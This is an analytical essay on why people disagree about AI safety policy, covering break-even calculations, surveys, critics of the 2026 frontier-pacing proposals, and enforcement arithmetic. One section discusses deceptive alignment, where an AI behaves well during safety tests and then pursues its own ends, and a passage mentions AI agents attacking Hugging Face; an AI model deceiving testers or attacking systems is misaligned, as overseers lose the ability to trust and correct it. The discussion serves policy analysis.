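In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball published a proposal in *Time* magazine. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that spring and put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at about 70%. Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, was far less worried. They had taken opposite sides on SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. But they agreed that AI companies should tell the public when their unreleased models reach important new capabilities, publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, publish their arguments that the models are safe, and protect employees who report dangers.

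A year later a larger group did something similar. Kokotajlo, Lifland and others who wrote *AI 2027* published a statement of common ground in the magazine *Asterisk* with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems must not control critical infrastructure, that transparency and auditing are useful, and that governments should build the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that it would be bad for a company to let AI rapidly improve itself in secret.

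The agreement does not extend to costly measures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to backfire, while Lifland wants a pause. The break-even calculation shows why people might agree on a low-cost measure and disagree about a high-cost one, even if they agree on how much each would reduce the risk. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000. A disclosure rule that costs 0.05 and removes 1% of the risk breaks even at a risk of 0.5%. A long pause that costs 50 and removes half of the risk breaks even at 10%.

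| | Benefit of disclosure (cost 0.05) | Benefit of pause (cost 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk 1% | 0.1 | 5 |
| Risk 70% | 7 | 350 |

Both people should want the disclosure rule, but only the one at 70% should want the pause. People who disagree have another reason to want disclosure, since each may expect the published facts to prove the other wrong.

Some people who don't see themselves as cautious also support slowing AI. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defends a slowdown on behalf of accelerationists, who want technology to advance quickly, with the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". On that reasoning, a slowdown could be worth having even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

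In September 2026 President Trump called fears about AI safety a hoax. Yet two weeks later the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Amodei, it recommends much the same measure that Anthropic had just adopted, which is to have outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. The accord required little of the administration and was not legally binding.

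### Why people at 1% and 99% still tend to disagree

At the extremes, people's policy views match their risk estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and he wants a worldwide halt. Yann LeCun dismisses the danger and opposes slowing down.

There is an argument that people should agree about AI policy more than they do. Someone who counts all future generations should be willing to postpone superintelligence by some decades to avoid even a 1% chance of extinction, because the delay is tiny compared with everything humanity might lose. On this view, estimates of 1% and 99% lead to the same policy, and only a vanishingly small estimate would justify hurrying. But the argument assumes that the delay would remove a good part of the risk and that people give the far future that much weight. Someone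 who cares mainly about people now alive has to weigh the risk against the diseases that AI might cure in their lifetime. A person with a fatal illness could reasonably accept a 1% risk for the chance of a cure, but hardly a 99% risk.

Legislators also vote on many provisions, such as those on testing, liability, chips and research funding, and never on the single question of whether anyone should build superintelligence. The provisions' break-even probabilities are spread across the whole range. Many of them fall between the estimates of two people who put the risk at 1% and 99%, but few fall between estimates of 10% and 15%.

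Large differences in risk estimates usually lead people to favor different policies, but someone who thinks catastrophe is likely may still oppose government involvement because they expect officials to make things worse.

### What surveys show

People who write joint articles across a divide are a poor sample, since they are unusually willing to look for agreement. Surveys can do better if the same respondents answer questions about both risk and policy. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) did this in *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds*, using a 2023 survey of about 1,100 American adults designed to be nationally representative. Respondents rated the risk from AI and said whether they supported mild measures, such as slowing AI development, and strong ones, such as banning some advanced systems. People who perceived more risk were more likely to support both kinds of measure,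 which is evidence against the idea that beliefs about risk hardly matter to policy views.

Trust in government also predicted support for both kinds of measure, while people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to want restrictions. Trust in government probably reflects, among other things, whether a person expects officials to write a sensible rule and enforce it. If so, public support also depends on whether people expect a measure to work. But trust is a crude proxy for that expectation, because people may also trust a government simply because their own party runs it. The analysis didn't measure how far respondents thought each restriction would reduce the risk, so it can't show whether that belief matters more than beliefs about the size of the risk. Both associations with trust were statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them, but they weren't necessarily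 strong.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers that produced a median extinction estimate of 5% shows the same pattern as the joint statements. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserves higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. This is roughly what the formula predicts, because research is cheap and a slowdown is expensive. However, the results are totals for the whole group, so they don't show whether the researchers who favored slower progress were the ones who saw the most danger.

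### The 2026 debate about slowing down

The best recent test of what people dispute is the argument over "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI models. It began in July 2026 with a letter from employees of the leading companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wanted the ability to slow development later and did not ask for a slowdown yet, so a person could sign without believing that the danger already justified one.

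Amodei went further on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. His essay proposed three steps:

1. Companies admit embedded evaluators, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, who check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
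3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes how he ranked possible international agreements by how hard they would be to reach. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still, and a general slowdown or pause would be the hardest.

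Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal within hours, as did Elon Musk. Altman accepted that safety work has "significant costs" and said that pacing would be well worth them. Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, adds that Altman wanted the government's help mainly with international coordination. Other supporters wanted the companies to act without waiting for new laws. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the labs to immediately negotiate a joint pacing framework that outside parties could verify, alongside whatever governments might do.

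Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. A waiting period would limit how quickly models could help build their successors, and the government could block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

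### What the critics dispute

Thirteen critics of the proposals represent the opposition reasonably well. Some reject the proposals entirely, while others want something tougher. Their objections concern the level of risk, the cost, the proposers' motives, or whether the measure would help. Those who doubt it would help argue that it isn't feasible, can't be enforced, would backfire, or would do too little even if it worked as planned.

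Only two of the thirteen clearly dispute the risk level. President Trump called the safety fears a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Schwartz, 2026, *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails*). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls the thesis that superintelligence would kill everyone "extremely incorrect" (Goertzel, 2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*), though rejecting that thesis still leaves room for a moderate risk.

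Seven critics question motives, more than raise any other kind of objection. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies can afford and their smaller rivals can't. He had responded similarly to the September essay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down by themselves, and to stop pretending they needed an antitrust exemption to "form a cartel".

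Critics who want regulation are also suspicious of the leading AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Goertzel doubts that Amodei ever meant the slowdown to succeed. Trump alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of "fearmongering" after Amodei wrote that a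 Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world.

Four critics think the measures would do too little. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets the risk level aside and says the core question is whether the measures address the risk. He doubts that they do, and cites an earlier statement by Anthropic that a pause by one lab would change little except which company leads. Lifland objects that the delay would be only a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, although he supports several parts of the proposed law. Sacks argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, which implies that a system of government approval would add little.

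Three of them worry about whether such measures are workable. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that regulation will have less force until companies develop scientifically valid ways to test their models. Lifland says the science of risk assessment is so poor that officials with the power to block dangerous models would constantly face contested judgement calls. He would still give them that power, because he trusts the companies even less.

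Four commentators raise the question of enforcement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Tabassi said the audits remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish their commitments, and Sacks questioned METR's independence. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that restrictions will be hard to maintain until China, the United States and the big labs negotiate together, since each will slow down only if it believes the others will.

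Three people object to the cost of regulation. Trump said that regulation could bankrupt the industry and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Sacks said that large labs could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Gomez feared that it would concentrate power in a handful of companies in one country.

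Claims that a measure would backfire are the hardest to count. Guo said that fearmongering and confrontation would "only disrupt the process of global AI governance". We can read this as a claim that Amodei's approach damages the cooperation it needs. The more familiar worry, that China would catch up, is a claim of backfire only for some speakers. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, so for him a slowdown that gave China the lead would backfire, but Trump dismisses the danger and would see losing the lead as a loss like losing a market.

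Counting each critic once for each thing he or she disputes gives 24 objections:

- Motive, 7: Trump, Sacks, Guo, Gomez, Karpf, Noah, Goertzel
- Too little effect, 4: Sacks, Downes, Lifland, Mowshowitz
- Enforceability, 4: Sacks, Tabassi, Strand, Karpf
- Tractability, 3: Wachter, Tabassi, Lifland
- Cost, 3: Trump, Sacks, Gomez
- Risk level, 2: Trump, Goertzel
- Backfire, 1: Guo

Nine of the thirteen dispute a measure's effect in at least one way, and two dispute the level of risk. The nine would fall to eight if Guo's remark were read purely as an attack on motives, and would rise again if Trump's worry about China were counted as a claim that a measure would backfire. Either way, the results support the claim that many arguments about AI policy are about whether a measure would work.

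This count has two serious weaknesses. It covers only people whom journalists chose to quote or who chose to write, and someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense has little reason to study the details of a waiting period, so it probably understates how common that opinion is. It also gives all critics equal weight, though one of the two who dispute the risk level is the president, who can veto a federal law. VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after the September essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. If Trump's dismissal of the danger is the main reason, then the dispute over the size of the risk has mattered more in practice than all the objections about the measures' effects combined. But he also named costs, and his posts don't show which mattered more to him.

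### Stated reasons and real ones

We can learn from a stated objection what a critic is willing to defend in public, but not whether the critic would change sides if someone resolved it. A politician who thinks the danger is imaginary may prefer to call a bill unworkable, because that argument can also persuade people who fear AI. A company that wants protection from competitors may prefer to talk about extinction. People can also deceive themselves into believing whichever reason suits the policy they already wanted.

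One way to test whether a stated objection is the real one is to meet it and see whether the opposition continues. In September Sacks opposed any approval process that would override product liability. In November Amodei met part of that objection by writing that new AI laws should not weaken existing liability, but Sacks still called the plan regulatory capture. His reaction fits his original reasons, because the November plan also let the government block training and releases, which is close to the approval regime he had rejected all along. It therefore doesn't show that liability was never the real issue. A better test would be a bill that gave the government no such power and exempted the small custom models he said he was worried about. If he opposed that too, we would have good reason to look for another motive.

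What people give up is also some evidence of their sincerity. Amodei says that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which is a large sacrifice for a company in a close race. But, as Karpf notes, Amodei did not delay Anthropic's share sale, whereas OpenAI said that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Such choices are very little evidence of whether a measure reduces risk, because a self-serving rule can work and a sincere sacrifice can achieve almost nothing. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

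The seven objections about motive therefore don't show whether a waiting period or an embedded evaluator would reduce the risk, though they are a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic draft the law and check compliance. To find out whether two people disagree about a measure's effect, someone would have to ask each of them for two forecasts of the risk, one with the measure and one without. Lifland came closer than most by putting numbers on what the proposals would do, but he gave them in weeks and months of delay, and people also dispute how much a month of delay reduces the risk.

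## Can the two disputes be kept apart?

Asking people for one forecast with a measure and one without helps only if they can judge the danger and the measure separately, and often they can't. A single belief about AI may shape both answers, and people who dislike a remedy may convince themselves that there is no problem. A government's alarm about a risk also affects how well it enforces the rules. Nobody has ever seen a measure prevent an AI catastrophe, so a measure's effect may be as hard to estimate as the risk.

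### When one belief drives both answers

Advanced AI systems might learn to recognise a safety test, behave well until it is over and then pursue their own ends, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. If it is common and hard to detect, AI is very dangerous and a law that requires safety tests will do little to reduce the danger, whereas tests would catch much of the smaller danger that remains if it is rare or easy to detect. Someone who becomes more worried about deceptive alignment should therefore raise their estimate of the risk and lower their estimate of what testing can do.

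In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the two outlooks in similar terms. People who expect superintelligence see deceptive alignment as a time bomb, because a superintelligent system could defeat any attempt to expose it. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect deception, and many defences lie outside the model. They doubt that evidence will ever resolve the difference between these worldviews.

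They also argue that whether some measures help or do harm depends on which view of AI is right. Their main example is *nonproliferation*, or limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). If superintelligence is coming, nonproliferation helps because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. If AI is an ordinary technology, the same policy does harm by concentrating the market. Many products then depend on the same few models, so a single flaw exposes all of them, much as worms once spread through Windows computers. Encouraging open models gives more people the means to defend themselves if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain.

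This link between the risk and the effect of a measure changes the arithmetic. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that AI will be hard to control and that it will be an ordinary technology. The figures are invented:

| | AI is hard to control | AI is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without new measures | 40% | 1% |
| Effect of a testing law | 5% | 50% |
| Effect of strict licensing | 60% | −50% |

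The testing law would remove 2 percentage points of risk in her first scenario and half a point in the second, an average of 1.25. Multiplying her overall risk of 20.5% by the law's average effect of 27.5% gives 5.6 points, more than four times the correct figure. The result is too high because the law removes a larger share of the risk in the scenario where the risk is smaller.

For licensing, the mistake understates the benefit instead. Licensing would cut the risk by 24 percentage points if AI is hard to control and raise it by half a point if AI is ordinary, for an average cut of 11.75 points. Calculating the benefit from the average effect of 5% gives only about one point.

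The formula for net benefit still works if *e* is the share of the *total* risk that the measure removes. That share is about 6% (1.25 / 20.5) for the testing law and about 57% (11.75 / 20.5) for licensing. In effect, she has to weight each scenario by how much of the risk it contains.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this case for licensing, partly because they think superintelligence less likely. They also care about harms that a calculation about catastrophe leaves out, such as inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. Most of those harms belong in the cost of the measure, *C*, and they could make licensing not worth adopting even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that licensing would work in either scenario, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, training keeps getting cheaper and malicious developers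 can ignore a licence. If the effect in the first scenario is 2% instead of 60%, the average benefit falls from 11.75 points to 0.15.

This argument about enforcement is the best reply to the claim that worldviews settle everything. Someone who expects superintelligence can accept the argument without becoming any less afraid. People also combine positions on the two disputes in ways their worldview doesn't predict. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI but suggests that their policy conclusions may be right anyway. It argues that if AI is extraordinary, it would be too dangerous for the West to slow its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

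For some measures, the worldview affects only how much they would help. Both sides endorsed transparency and government expertise in *Asterisk*. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect early warning systems and mandatory incident reporting to help whatever AI turns out to be.

### Alarm pays for enforcement

The effect of an AI safety law can depend on how large officials think the risk is. A government that considers AI catastrophe remote will not hire many inspectors to enforce the law. If it becomes frightened, it may back the same law with a large budget, serious penalties and pressure on other countries to follow.

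In 2026 some advocates of AI safety took this further and argued that the main obstacle is now a lack of political will. They said that researchers already know of dozens of useful precautions, but companies under competitive pressure don't adopt them, and governments don't insist because few officials have ever had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA, to stop people buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus, is cheap and has had supporters for years. The American government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but in mid-2026 it was still not compulsory. If the advocates are right, persuading officials that the risk is high is one way to make measures more effective.

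But a law's effect depends on how alarmed the government is, which may not match the true risk or any one legislator's opinion of it. Suppose inspectors would catch 20% of breaches under a calm government and 80% under an alarmed one. If the government is calm, a legislator who puts the risk at 30% and a colleague who puts it at 1% should both expect inspectors to catch 20%, so they can agree about enforcement while disagreeing about the danger.

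Whether a lack of will is the bottleneck is a factual question, and the evidence is mixed. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people on both sides of the AI debate support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them. They suggest that the bottleneck is instead the veto points and procedures that have accumulated over decades and left the American government bad at ordinary policymaking. Those who blame a lack of will could fairly answer that agreement among experts doesn't show that officials are alarmed.

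Two cases make a better test because officials really were alarmed and the government had the will to act. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet. By the time it passed, it covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. American officials also feared that encryption would hide criminals from the police. They restricted its export, proposed that the government should always have access to encrypted communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and later executive decisions undid the restrictions.

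Nuclear weapons are the advocates' best example. Fear of nuclear war sustained a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy. But Kapoor and Narayanan note that the regime was enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and think that restricting access to dangerous capabilities would gain a few months at most. If they are right, even a frightened government would struggle to enforce such restrictions, though it could easily make DNA screening compulsory.

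Alarm may also lead governments to put more effort into less effective measures. Protecting hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the executive alone can issue an order to a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan think this makes such an order tempting even when it would achieve less.

Persuasion is also harder than the argument implies. Across 76 experiments with about 76,000 participants in the United States, attempts to change attitudes to climate change shifted those attitudes by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on average. They moved support for climate policies even less than belief in climate change. The comparison with AI is loose, because the experiments mostly tested brief messages to ordinary people, while AI advocates hope to hold repeated conversations with perhaps a thousand decision-makers.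 Still, the results suggest that someone can accept that a danger exists without coming to support the remedy. No new law followed in the eleven weeks after public alarm about AI rose sharply in September 2026, though Congress rarely passes anything that fast.

Political will is probably necessary for any measure that companies or foreign governments want to resist. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that it is the only thing missing.

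### When people dislike the remedy

People may also doubt a risk because they dislike the proposed responses to it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea in four studies, mainly to find out why American Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats about environmental science. Three of the studies were experiments, with 120 to 188 participants each, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014).

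In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. They then assessed a proposed remedy, which was either regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market approach, such as new green technology. Only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market approach. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

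Liberals showed a similar bias when they disliked the remedy. In an experiment about violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

A gap of 33 percentage points is very large, but the samples were small. If there were 30 Republicans in each group, for example, the margin of error would be about 23 points either way, so the true gap could be as small as 10. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples would give a clearer picture. Part of the result may also come from distrust of the source, which can be reasonable. A reader who sees a temperature forecast next to a call for a carbon tax may suspect that the forecaster has a political agenda and trust the forecast less.

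Later work supports the basic finding. In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) found in four more experiments that issues on which the parties did not differ became divisive once people saw them paired with a conservative or liberal solution. People played down a problem if the solution clashed with their politics and exaggerated it if the solution suited them, which the paper calls "solution attraction". One experiment suggested that this happens partly because people believe one party's gain must be the other's loss. Two of the three authors also wrote the 2014 paper, so this is not an independent replication.

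Studies that only observe people's opinions can't show which belief came first. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) surveyed about 1,050 Americans on whether they believed in climate change and whether they supported one of two policies, a cap-and-trade scheme or a carbon tax that returns its revenue. Belief predicted support among Democrats, independents and Republicans, accounting for roughly 15% of the variation among Democrats and 40% in the other two groups. But the researchers acknowledge that opposition to the policy could have reduced belief in the problem. The same uncertainty applies to PsyPost's *Psychological link found between climate change denial and belief in free market* (2016), which reports that people who worry about the economy and strongly support free markets may be more sceptical about climate change.

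Americans who perceived more risk from AI in 2023 were more likely to support restrictions on it. The natural reading is that fear led to support, but the survey is weaker evidence for this if people's views on regulation also shape how large they think the risk is. Some respondents may have disliked government control of technology first and then decided that AI was fairly safe. Others may have wanted to restrict the big technology companies for years and seen AI risk as a good reason to do so. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same evidence about AI risk, describing a licensing scheme to some and prizes for safety research to others, and then asking everyone how large the risk is.

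The bias can also run in reverse, when people express doubts about the risk as complaints about a measure. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that many scholars who opposed California's SB 1047 thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. They say the scholars thought so because they found the bill's justification unconvincing and did not share its unstated premises. So their objection to government power rested partly on doubt about the danger. If they had thought a catastrophe likely, many would probably have accepted the powers, as most people accept that a government may close a city during an epidemic.

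Some AI safety groups that support regulation also hide their reasons. They leave the risk of extinction out of their submissions to governments because they fear officials will stop reading if they mention it. An official who sees only the recommended measure may argue about its cost and wording for months without learning why the group wants it.

If nobody can show that a measure is feasible in practice, we can ask critics to assume it would work and see whether they still oppose it. We can also check whether they apply the objection consistently. Laws against insider trading and tax evasion are hard to enforce too, so someone who supports those but rejects an AI law because some companies would cheat presumably has a further reason.

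These biases make people's reported estimates less trustworthy, but the two questions remain separate. Campbell told Duke Today that a proposed solution logically "should not influence one’s belief in the problem". His experiments could detect a bias only because how much the planet will warm is a different question from how good a carbon tax would be. It is therefore better to ask people about the size of a risk before they hear what anyone wants to do about it.

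### Nobody has seen the effect either

Even unbiased people may have nothing to base an estimate on. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about estimates of the risk, but much of their argument also applies to estimates of how much a measure would reduce it.

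One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. AI has never come close to wiping out humanity, and the events people compare such a catastrophe to, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether we would lose control of a superintelligence. There are also no cases of a law preventing one or failing to. But other industries have similar measures, such as resident supervisors in banks and mandatory accident reports for airlines, so there is some evidence about whether companies obey such rules and whether inspectors notice when they don't.

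Another way is to work from a reliable theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as asteroids get larger. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. Researchers have no comparable theory of how people would lose control of AI, or of how much risk an extra month of safety research removes.

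That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and even a good record gives us little reason to trust it on very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never gives a figure below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. With the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster got the better score. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, it would take about a hundred million.

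Judging a measure's effect from outcomes would be no easier, because we would have to compare a world with the measure to one without it, and we only get to see one. Suppose a law cuts the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.67%. Even if we could watch copies of the Earth, we would need nearly 12,000 with the law and as many without it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the law cut the risk from 30% to 20%, we would still need about 290 of each.

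Evidence from today's AI is of limited use for both questions. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe current technology rather than the future systems people fear. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that works on current models may fail on much more capable ones.

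In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the consequences of policies are deeply uncertain, "not just in magnitude but also in direction". They are also more cautious about the danger of backfire there than in their 2024 essay, writing only that nonproliferation "might make catastrophic risks worse".

The objection is partly right, because we can't measure a law's effect on extinction directly. But we can break the effect into steps and observe some of them. Suppose a testing law covers 80% of dangerous models, the tests catch half of those, and companies fix or withhold 75% of the models that fail. If the danger comes only from released models, the law reduces it by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 30%. Within a year or two, inspectors could learn a good deal about how many models the law covers and what companies do after a failed test. Researchers can plant known flaws in a model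 and count how many the tests find, although that may overstate how well the tests would catch a model that hides its flaws.

A measure reduces risk only if every step works, so one bad result can be enough to show that it does little. If companies ignore every failed test, a law requiring the tests achieves almost nothing, however dangerous AI is. Good results are much weaker evidence that a measure works, because a step that nobody can observe, such as detecting deception by a superintelligence, may still fail.

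Some errors also cancel when we compare two forecasts. Suppose someone exaggerates every AI risk tenfold. She puts the risk at 10% without the law and 6.7% with it, when the true figures are 1% and 0.67%. She is still right that the law removes a third of the risk. The errors do not cancel if she exaggerates by a different factor with the law than without it, for instance because she is wrong about how easily an AI could deceive the testers.

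Forecasts about the nearer steps can also build a track record. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, which a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus wrote in reply to the 2024 essay, argues that probabilities make people accountable by showing who consistently predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. The same method could show who is good at predicting whether companies will comply with a new rule, but it is less clear that those people would be good at predicting extinction.

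Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from legitimacy that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so advocates of a restriction have to justify the risk estimate behind it. By the same principle, those advocates should have to show that the restriction would help. This sets a higher bar for a ban on open models than for a grant to safety researchers. But advocates of any policy still have to estimate its effects, even if it is supposed to help at any level of risk.

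### Asking about each scenario

People can separate the two disputes by filling in a table like the legislator's and then saying how likely they think each scenario is. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is hard to control, David thinks there is a 10% chance, and both accept every figure in the table. Carla's overall risk estimate is then 36.1% and David's is 4.9%. Carla expects the testing law to remove about 5% of the risk, and David expects it to remove about 13%. Both differences come entirely from their disagreement about which scenario is true. Evidence about whether AI systems deceive their testers might therefore narrow their disagreement, but a study of how well companies comply with testing laws would not.

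Now suppose Emma agrees with Carla that there is a 90% chance that AI is hard to control, but thinks that in that case strict licensing would remove only 2% of the risk, because developers would move abroad. She therefore expects licensing to remove about 2% of the total risk, while Carla expects about 60%. They agree about the danger, but need evidence about whether governments can stop developers from moving.

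The method requires people to reason about scenarios they don't believe in. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. Someone who holds that view may refuse to fill in the first column, and then the argument has to start with the risk.

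## What decides whether a measure can be carried out and enforced?

For a proposed measure to lower a risk, someone has to adopt it, the people it covers have to comply, someone usually has to check that they do, and the required precautions have to work. Some of the benefit can be lost at each step, and the losses compound.

Suppose a law requires AI developers to take precautions with their most dangerous models. It covers 60% of the relevant developers, 70% of those comply, and the precautions remove 40% of the risk from each company that follows them. The law then removes 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 17%, of the total risk. An advocate who mentions only the 40% overstates the law's effect by more than a factor of two.

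Even if the precautions removed all the risk from every company that followed them, the law would cut the total by only 42%, because the other 58% comes from companies that are exempt or disobey. With the original precautions, full compliance alone would raise the reduction from 17% to 24%, and full coverage alone would raise it to 28%. Inspections aren't a separate factor in this calculation because they help mainly by raising the 70% compliance rate.

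The calculation assumes that a law covering a given share of developers covers the same share of the risk, which is rarely quite true. If one reckless company that the law doesn't cover accounts for 70% of the risk and nine others share the rest equally, a law that covers six of those nine covers only 20% of the risk, and its effect falls from 17% to under 6%.

The assumption also fails if any one developer can cause the catastrophe and the danger is high. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 20% chance of causing it, for a total risk of 89%. If four of them take precautions that cut their risk by 40%, the simple sum gives a fall of 16%. But the total falls only to 84%, a cut of under 6%, because at least one of the other six will probably cause the catastrophe anyway. If each developer's chance is 1%, the same precautions cut the total by about 15%, and the simple sum is nearly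 right. Neither calculation accounts for a developer that ignores the law and grows at the expense of those that obey it.

### Getting a measure adopted

Bills are often narrowed before they become law. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by Wiener. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model generally must be reported only if it kills or injures someone. Wiener now says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

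A weaker bill can be the better choice if it is more likely to pass. A bill that would remove 17% of the risk but has only a 25% chance of passing removes about 4% on average. One that would remove only 8% but has an 80% chance removes more than 6%. A bill that passes can also become a model for other laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that New York and Illinois have followed California's approach.

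A law can pass before anyone is in place to apply it. The European Union's AI Act relies on national authorities to enforce many of its rules, and each country had to name a single point of contact by August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the European Commission they had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing reported by the Chinese business news site Yicai.

### Voluntary promises

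The best evidence on whether AI companies keep promises that nobody enforces comes from the United States. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model.

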